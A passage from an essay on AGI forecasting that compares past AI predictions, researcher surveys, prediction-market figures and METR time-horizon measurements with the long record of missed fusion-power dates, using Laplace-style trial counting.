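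Mathematics has better records, because unsolved conjectures remain on record. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for the research group AI Impacts, used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. The list dates from 2014 and was updated in 2020. The analysis included unsolved conjectures and counted the years each had stayed open, which avoided the mistake of averaging over only the solved ones.

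The results closely fit a curve on which half of the conjectures are still open after 117 years, a quarter after 234 and an eighth after 351. On such a curve, an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year, however old it is.

Under Laplace's rule, the chance would fall with age. Davidson's version of the rule, set to the same half-life, would leave a quarter of the conjectures open after 351 years, twice as many as the fitted curve. The disagreement is larger for the time-invariant rule:

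| Years open so far | Chance of a solution within 20 years, constant rate | The same, time-invariant rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11% | 50% |
| 100 | 11% | 17% |
| 300 | 11% | 6% |

A constant rate is surprising because mathematicians should solve the easier conjectures first. Growth in the number of mathematicians may explain this. If an old conjecture gets more attention each year than it used to, the chance of solving it in a given year could stay level while the chance per unit of effort falls.

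The fit may also be wrong. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make old problems look easier than they are and could hide a falling rate. Few of the conjectures had been open for very long, so the curve is uncertain for the oldest problems. The study provides no evidence for the falling rate that Laplace's rule predicts, but it can't rule one out.

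The rate may also have changed since 2020, when the data end. Scientific American reports that language models have helped with open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by finding existing results. In at least two cases, though, a model produced an original proof for an unsolved problem with little human input. A rate averaged over centuries can't be used to predict the arrival of a new tool like this.

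## Seventy years of predictions about AI

AI researchers have predicted advances both too early and too late. The founders of the field expected human-level machines decades too early. In 2022, researchers thought AI would need about three more years to write a simple sorting program, although it had been able to do so since 2021.

### The founders' forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the original sources of many famous predictions. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people often exaggerate how much hype there was even then.

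The British mathematician I. J. Good made the clearest series of dated predictions. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. If we treat the last two predictions as having the same goal, his date moved 16 years later in eight years, a slip rate of 2 years of delay per calendar year.

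Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. That prediction failed too, because even if the problem counts as substantially solved today, solving it took about sixty years.

The most quoted prediction is Herbert Simon's from 1960, that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to describe the jobs that people would still have in 1980, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so it is unclear whether he meant human-level AI. This context makes his forecast much milder about employment. However, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, which is compatible with machines being able to do all of them. His claim that machines would be technologically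 capable of any human work by 1980 was still wrong.

Another famous quotation may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation "made up". The magazine also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined a robot exploring the moon for months, though the real one could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he had expected AI to take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. Given Minsky's denial and the article's errors, the quotation shouldn't be counted as a missed prediction.

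Famous quotations are also a poor guide to what most researchers believed. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. About 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. Only the largest group's forecast has not been proven wrong.

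Someone in the 1960s could have found good reasons to doubt the optimists. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in a 1965 report, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right about the methods of the time, for roughly the right reasons. But judging the two sides by their credentials would have given the wrong answer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) concludes that the plans drawn up for the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956 should have seemed much more reliable than an outsider's criticism.

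### Two decades with hardly any dates

According to Muehlhauser, experts rarely discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The claim that AI has always been 20 years away does not fit this period, when few people were giving dates.

Hype returned in the early 1980s, this time mostly about *expert systems*, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. By 1986, one was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which senior researchers warned their colleagues that expectations were too high.

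One large collection of predictions contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made the other. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it might match the brain. The failures of expert systems weren't missed predictions of human-level AI.

### Is AI always 15 to 25 years away?

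The best-known study of these forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* by Armstrong and Sotala (2012). They used a database of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of those 95 forecasts to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey.

The most common forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 "expert" predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 "non-expert" predictions (39%) put it 16 to 25 years away. They found no support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

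Armstrong and Sotala's most damning conclusion was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that this conclusion was based on a spreadsheet error. The column that supposedly identified experts actually recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. An expert who gave an argument could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and five people appeared in both groups.

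When Armstrong sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, the groups looked quite different:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that the general case against expert forecasts survives, because experts still disagree widely and many of their past predictions have failed. This argument is reasonable because the corrected table shows that the groups disagree but can't show which is more accurate.

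The average "expert" date depends heavily on whom we ask. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* puts the median date predicted by AGI researchers 18 years before that of other AI researchers, though part of that gap may come from optimists choosing to work on AGI.

Armstrong and Sotala also compared all 95 predictions with the 15 that had already failed. Predicted waits for AI were similar in both sets, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a sign that recent forecasters were making the same mistakes as earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a selection effect. A forecast made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave AI less than 22 years, so a forecast of 50 years would not be among the failures, however bad the reasoning behind it. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waits than the rest. That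 they didn't suggests that recent forecasts differed from old ones.

AI Impacts found that forecasts made before and after 2000 had similar waits, and that the correlation between the year of a forecast and the predicted wait was only 0.13. If waits stay the same as the years pass, the typical slip rate is about 1, meaning the predicted date moves about a year later with each year that passes. But most of the forecasts were recent, so the correlation is weak evidence about the long run. The six individual statements made before 1980 all gave waits below the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

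By contrast, the median estimate in Michie's much larger survey was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005, although the survey seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50. The founders who made public predictions were probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

The database also contains fewer independent opinions than forecasts. Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 individual forecasts and found that about 70% came from three groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. (He lists another 29 as "other", which would make 75 in total, so that number should probably be 19.) Many of the futurists discussed AI on the same mailing lists, so their agreement is weak evidence.

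### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys don't rely on people who choose to publish a date, but respondents still choose whether to answer. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, rising to 90% by 2075.

The longest series comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This standard is stricter than the definition of AGI used here because it includes physical work. AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question.

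The table shows the median answers. Negative slip rates mean that the expected date moved closer.

| Survey | Every task | Slip rate | Every occupation | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | 2138 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | −0.3 | 2164 | 4.3 |
| 2023 | 2047 | −12 | 2116 | −48 |
| 2024 | 2042 | −5 | 2098 | −18 |

The expected wait changed in both series, unlike in the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. For machines that can do every task, it fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. The largest drop came between the 2022 survey, which closed shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues.

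But the researchers clearly didn't have precise dates in mind. The answers to the two questions were 77 years apart in 2016 and still 56 years apart in 2024. Between 2016 and 2022 the answers moved in opposite directions, so somebody could have used the same surveys to claim either that researchers were becoming more optimistic or that they were becoming more pessimistic.

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

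A newer panel expects a longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median date for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, is 2047.

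If we treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs, accounting for the condition lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% (half of 80%). The chance reaches 50% around 2057.

The panel's definition covers only non-physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as human labor. That should be easier to achieve than AI Impacts' goal, yet the panel expects it later. The definitions can't explain this gap, so the two groups seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve.

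Some researchers think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 22% said that AGI exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 52% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, though not necessarily virtually all of them, at least as well as a well-trained person. The sample is small, but the split suggests that people will disagree about whether many current predictions have come true.

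### Tasks that arrived early

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI as too pessimistic until AGI exists. Forecasts of smaller achievements can already be wrong in either direction.

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 32 milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), compared their median dates with what had happened by June 2023. Here are some of them:

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
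|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
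| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not yet |

The 2016 forecasts did well, with six milestones coming earlier than expected and six later, by Alexander's count. The 2022 forecasts did much worse, with nine milestones coming early and none late. Three of those nine had happened before researchers answered the survey. ChatGPT achieved another five about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

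The score of nine to none is slightly unfair. None of the 2022 forecasts gave a date before 2024, so by June 2023 events could have come earlier than forecast but not later. A list of failed AGI predictions has the opposite bias, because only predictions that were too early have had time to fail.

The size of the errors is better evidence. Researchers had given eight of the milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If the 32 forecasts had been well calibrated, we would expect only about three such surprises, however long we waited. The eight weren't independent, since one product caused five of them, but the researchers had clearly underestimated language models.

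Alexander suggests that researchers pick a number of years that sounds right for a problem of a given difficulty, and give roughly the same number whenever someone asks. Over the six years between surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, a slip rate of 0.5. Six or seven years happened to be a good guess for several language tasks in 2016, but nearly the same guess was badly wrong in 2022, when those tasks were only months away or already done.

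Researchers may have underestimated AI even more in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, those surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof stands and we give Claude the credit despite its human partner, the survey's date was 24 years too late.

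*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed sharply about whether AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it at least an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. A solution in 2026 would favor the first group, but it wouldn't show that the second group was foolish, because events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time.

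Skill at forecasting other subjects doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, but that their forecasts of growth in the computing used to train AI have already proved wrong. In 2023, Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters that had studied AI much more closely, gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030.

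### Forecasts that moved back and forth

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make scored predictions, has two long-running questions about general AI. The easier one, on "weakly general AI", requires a system that can pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a version of the Turing test. The harder one, on the "first general AI system", adds tasks such as answering expert-level questions and assembling a Lego set.

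| Question | Median in August 2025 | Median in July 2026 | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | April 2027 | August 2028 | 1.5 |
| First general AI system | July 2032 | October 2032 | 0.3 |

The median forecast for the easier goal was 2055 around 2020, and it has moved about 27 years earlier in the six years since, an average slip rate of around −4.5. Within the last year, though, the goal went from 20 months away to 25 months away. Taken alone, that change looks like a receding promise, worse than the fusion joke, but over the whole period the forecast looks like one that started far too late.

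Part of the recent slip may come from how the question is written. As early as 2022, one leading forecaster worried less about whether AI could pass the tests than about whether any single system would take all of them. That concern matters more as the date gets closer.

The early swings in the predicted date were hard to justify. According to Alexander, forecasters moved it about 20 years earlier after the language model GPT-3 appeared, about 15 years later for no obvious reason, and then earlier again in 2022. But Metaculus forecasts do contain information. On 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, they beat Laplace's rule of succession by 0.88 points on the scoring scale used, compared with a margin of 1.25 points across all 1,373 questions.

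Detailed models have also been unstable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but his median had already moved to 2028. A forecaster who thinks success might come soon but could also take decades will usually have a median later than their most likely year.

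The group then moved its dates later. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, changed his median for AGI from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. His median moved three years later in 11 months, a slip rate of about 3.3. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new version of its model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version. An important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo also judged that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

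A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The update's subtitle is "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

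These reversals are a better sign than the steady slippage of fusion's official dates. But revisions of several years within months show how much each date depends on recent measurements and modelling choices, so relying on the exact year would be unwise.

The November revisions followed a new report from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks shorter forecasts were justified but that some people overreacted. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He writes that "past predictive failures are not what is important". Those failures matter less to someone who can judge the new evidence directly. Most readers can't, and the size of a forecaster's past revisions helps show them how wide a range to put around the next date.

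### Different errors for near tasks and distant goals

Past AI predictions have erred in different directions, so a forecaster can't correct for the errors by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years. The founders' public dates for human-level AI were much too early. Researchers' 2016 forecasts for specific tasks were about right on average, while their 2022 forecasts were often too late. The errors also depended on the kind of task. Language skills tended to arrive earlier than predicted, while laundry folding and Angry Birds were late.

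Past predictions suggest that people are too pessimistic about near goals and too optimistic about distant ones, but the evidence for that optimism is weaker than it looks. The only AGI forecasts that can have failed so far are those that predicted it too early. In 1972, 42% of Michie's respondents expected a wait of more than 50 years, and any who meant 200 years could still prove far too pessimistic.

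Researchers in 2022 underestimated how soon AI would be able to write essays and program, but that also doesn't prove that forecasts of AGI are too late. AGI requires virtually every cognitive skill, so one persistent weakness is enough to delay it, and the remaining tasks could be much harder than the ones AI has already learned.

People can forecast AI progress accurately and still expect the final goal too soon. 80,000 Hours thinks the heads of AI companies have been among the most accurate about recent advances, but still too optimistic. Their forecasts of what the next systems will do therefore deserve more trust than their dates for AGI. Someone who dismissed both because of the dates would have failed to anticipate much of what happened after 2022.

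## Whether AI forecasts should be discounted as much as fusion forecasts

People have been promising AGI for about as long as they have been promising fusion power, and neither exists. It is natural to conclude that anyone who doubts the next fusion date should doubt the next AGI date just as much. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. People have promised AGI for decades, and it has not arrived.
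2. Technologies with records like this have low hazard rates.
3. AGI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. Nothing else we know outweighs the record.

Anyone who accepts all four should think that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, whatever the heads of AI companies predict.

Axios came close to making this argument in 2025, when it described the industry's promised breakthroughs as "right around a corner it never seems to turn". Its best evidence was that when ChatGPT appeared, tech leaders predicted incredible advances within a few years, and two years later they were predicting the same thing. Axios also granted that the industry had made steady progress, so its case depends on how much that progress matters.

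When Elon Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, the computer scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. His example shows that AI can produce spectacular results in some areas while an older promise, the self-driving car, remains unfulfilled.

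In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam defends the fourth premise. He thinks the best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from tidy test problems, and that data from inside AI companies show much weaker performance on real work.

Davidson accepts the first premise but thinks it proves little, because repeated failures hardly change the forecast of someone who expected a long wait. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the fourth premise in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) He thinks recent measurements show that AI is already accelerating AI research, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

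The second premise is weaker than it looks, because lists of long-promised technologies usually leave out the ones that arrived. The third depends on which technologies we compare. AGI, fusion, space colonies and molecular nanotechnology were all supposed to bring abundance, and none has arrived. But people once made similar promises about electricity and mass production, which did arrive.

### What the bare count gives

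If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, there will have been 71 years of failure, counting from 1956. The table gives the chance of success in the following ten years, assuming one virtual success, alongside the figures for a fusion power plant after 75 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 | Fusion plant by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 12% |
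| 1/50 | 8% | 7% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Someone who knows only how long people have been trying to develop AI and fusion has no reason to treat the two differently. The forecast varies by more than a factor of four depending on the starting odds, but it is nearly the same for both technologies.

People often make AI look more promising by starting the count later. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics processors won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of today's AI builds on that approach. If we count only the 15 years from 2012 to 2026, Laplace's rule gives a 10/26 = 38% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, about three times the earlier estimate.

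But a forecast for fusion can use a new start date too. Commonwealth Fusion Systems started in 2018 to build smaller tokamaks around a new kind of superconducting magnet. Counting from then gives nine failures and a 50% chance of a fusion plant by the end of 2036. Anyone who uses a new start date for only one of the two technologies therefore needs to explain why.

Counting from 2012 instead of 1956 also matters much less if the first-trial probability is a realistic 1/300. The chance of AGI then rises only from 2.6% to 3.1%. Most of the 38% comes from Laplace's assumption that the first year had an even chance of success, which is hardly more believable for 2012 than for 1956.

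### Growth in research and computing

The forecasts for AI and fusion begin to differ when we count research effort instead of years. Suppose AI research keeps growing at Davidson's estimate of 11% a year, much faster than a typical field. Then the 71 years to the end of 2026 count as about 176 ordinary years of failure, and the next ten count as 25 more ordinary years. With starting odds of 1/300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises to 5%. The equivalent figure for fusion ranged from 0.8% if budgets stay flat to 4% if new investment doubles the total effort.

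Computing has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Davidson noted that spending on the largest training runs had risen more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. He described $100 million as a conservative assumption for the cost of the largest run in 2036. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 processors, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If each processor cost $2 an hour, the bill would have passed $100 million in about three weeks. AI developers have therefore probably passed Davidson's figure ten years early.

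This affects the forecast less than we might expect. One of Davidson's methods treats five doublings of computing as equivalent to one doubling of research, so a 1,000-fold increase in computing counts as about 33 ordinary years. Suppose the largest training runs of 2026 used 1,000 times as much computing as GPT-3 did in 2020, and that runs grow another 1,000-fold by 2036. The table compares the result with those from the other ways of counting. Every row except the last uses starting odds of 1/300.

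| What we count | Assumption about the next ten years | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | – | 2.6% |
| Research effort | The number of researchers stops growing | 3.5% |
| Research effort | Research keeps growing at 11% a year | 5% |
| Computing | Another 1,000-fold increase | 6% |
| Computing, with the log-uniform model | Another 1,000-fold increase | 15% |

The last row has the highest figure because its model includes a probable upper limit on the computation AGI needs, so each failed step makes the next more likely to succeed.

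Input growth may well slow. If computing grows only 100-fold in the next ten years, the 6% falls to 4%, and 10,000-fold growth would raise it only to 8%. The differences are small because trials are counted by percentage growth in computing, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of trials, however much it costs.

Another problem is that Davidson's formula treats inputs only as a cause of progress. He points out that companies hire more AI researchers partly because earlier research went well, so the field's growth is more encouraging than the formula implies. But a forecaster who later adds those good results as separate evidence risks counting them twice.

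The estimates also leave out research done by AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes what METR found when it spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. As of October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause.

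If the whole field ran at double speed for ten years, each year would contain twice as many trials, and the 5% forecast would rise to about 9%. That is still low because, in the formula, each extra trial is another attempt at a problem that might be almost arbitrarily hard.

### When elapsed time stops mattering

Suppose engineers have dug eight kilometers of a ten-kilometer tunnel and now dig one kilometer a year. They need two more years, no matter how long the first eight kilometers took or how many opening dates they have missed.

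This works only if we know how long the tunnel is, the measurement represents the work that remains, and the current speed continues. If all three hold, the remaining time is the remaining distance divided by the speed, and the history adds no further information.

Past failures matter when nobody knows how much progress a technology requires. If a tunnel's length is unknown, for example, eight kilometers dug without reaching the other side count as eight failed trials. A good measure of progress can still be a better unit for counting trials than the calendar year, but we can't use it to predict when the technology will arrive.

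METR's *time horizon* is the closest thing AI has to a measure of how far it has to go. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes how METR timed people with the right expertise on a set of software and reasoning tasks, then found the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The time a person needs is a good predictor of whether the system will succeed. In 2025 the best models almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about four hours.

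By METR's estimates, the horizon grew from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, and more recent estimates put the doubling time at about four. Here is how long it would take to get from 16 hours to three possible thresholds for AGI:

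| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (170 hours) | 3.4 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |

None of these waiting times depends on how many years have passed since 1956. If one of the thresholds did correspond to AGI and the trend continued, dismissing the forecast because people have been predicting AGI for seventy years would be the same mistake as ignoring the length of the tunnel.

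Other measures have improved quickly too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including about 15 points a year over the last two years. But we can't use the index to calculate when AGI will arrive, because no score on it corresponds to AGI.

AI systems have also come close to perfect scores on some tests soon after the tests appeared. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has since scored 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, the best score was below 1% in March 2026. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the test's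 standard conditions and 99.9% when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps.

Results like these are strong evidence against predictions that the tests would remain difficult for many years. But the tests don't measure how far a system is from AGI, and once a system scores 98%, they can't measure further improvement either.

### Fusion had good measures too

Fusion researchers could measure how far they were from their goal much better than AI researchers can. The Lawson criteria defined the state the fuel had to reach, and tokamaks approached it exponentially until progress stalled in 1995. A forecaster who extrapolated that progress in 1995 would have met the first two conditions for the tunnel calculation and still been wrong by decades.

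AI could stall in the same way if each new model needs a much more expensive training run. Astra's run was the largest OpenAI had done, and training runs can't keep growing faster than the economy forever. METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion, and it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation. Even if the conclusion is right, it covers only one year of a ten-year forecast.

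There are two reasons to expect a less severe stall in AI than in fusion. AI companies release new models every few months, so they can quickly try another approach if one fails, while tokamak researchers have waited decades for ITER. AI companies can also sell unfinished products. Nobody would buy a fusion reactor that produces two thirds of the energy it needs, but many customers will pay for an AI system that can do two thirds of a programmer's work, and that revenue can help fund the next system.

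### Whether the measures track the distance to AGI

In 2025 METR wrote that AI capabilities were clearly increasing very rapidly in some sense, but that it was unclear what this meant for real-world impact. Models still could not reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as assisting an executive remotely. METR offered the time horizon as a helpful way to understand what models could do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people use METR's chart. They often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

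Some of the problems are statistical. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error by a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates in the table by only about five months if the horizon doubles every four months. An error in the doubling time could move them by years. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the estimated doubling time.

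Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that doublings of the time horizon don't all represent the same amount of progress. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between about 2023 and 2025, so some of the growth in those years was less impressive than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so more recent growth is easier to interpret.

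Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection to every measure of AI. A degree Celsius is the same increase at any temperature, but no AI test has units like that. A small rise in a score could reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. If he is right, we can usually tell which of two systems is better but not by how much, so claims that AI is accelerating or slowing down are hard to support.

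In May 2026, METR also called measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

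A plausible cause of this gap is how companies train models. They reward correct answers, which works well in programming and mathematics because a computer can check the result. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, since nobody may know for years whether the choice was good.

The gap matters because the slowest skill to develop will set the date of AGI. We have years of programming measurements to extrapolate, but so few measurements of judgment that we can't say how far away success is or how quickly it is approaching. A forecaster who thinks judgment is the main obstacle therefore has to rely on counting failed predictions.

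Data from real work point in two directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These agents still failed on more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far below the 16-hour horizon on METR's tests. The results also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. So Naam's main complaint is fair: a system with a 16-hour horizon can't do half of everything that takes people 16 hours.

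But the table also shows that the agents improved quickly. In October they succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. If the tasks they could complete in real work were always a fifth as long as those in the tests, real work would be only about nine months behind, assuming task length doubled every four months.

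Naam argues that the lag is growing. He finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Both findings can be true if agents are quickly learning to do longer tasks sometimes but only slowly learning to do them reliably. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs reliability, so the 80% figure is probably the better guide to AGI. However, four months is a very short period for inferring a trend.

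The evidence of acceleration at Anthropic has similar weaknesses. METR's estimate relies on an index of easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Anthropic had the right to censor the report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave these answers very little weight.

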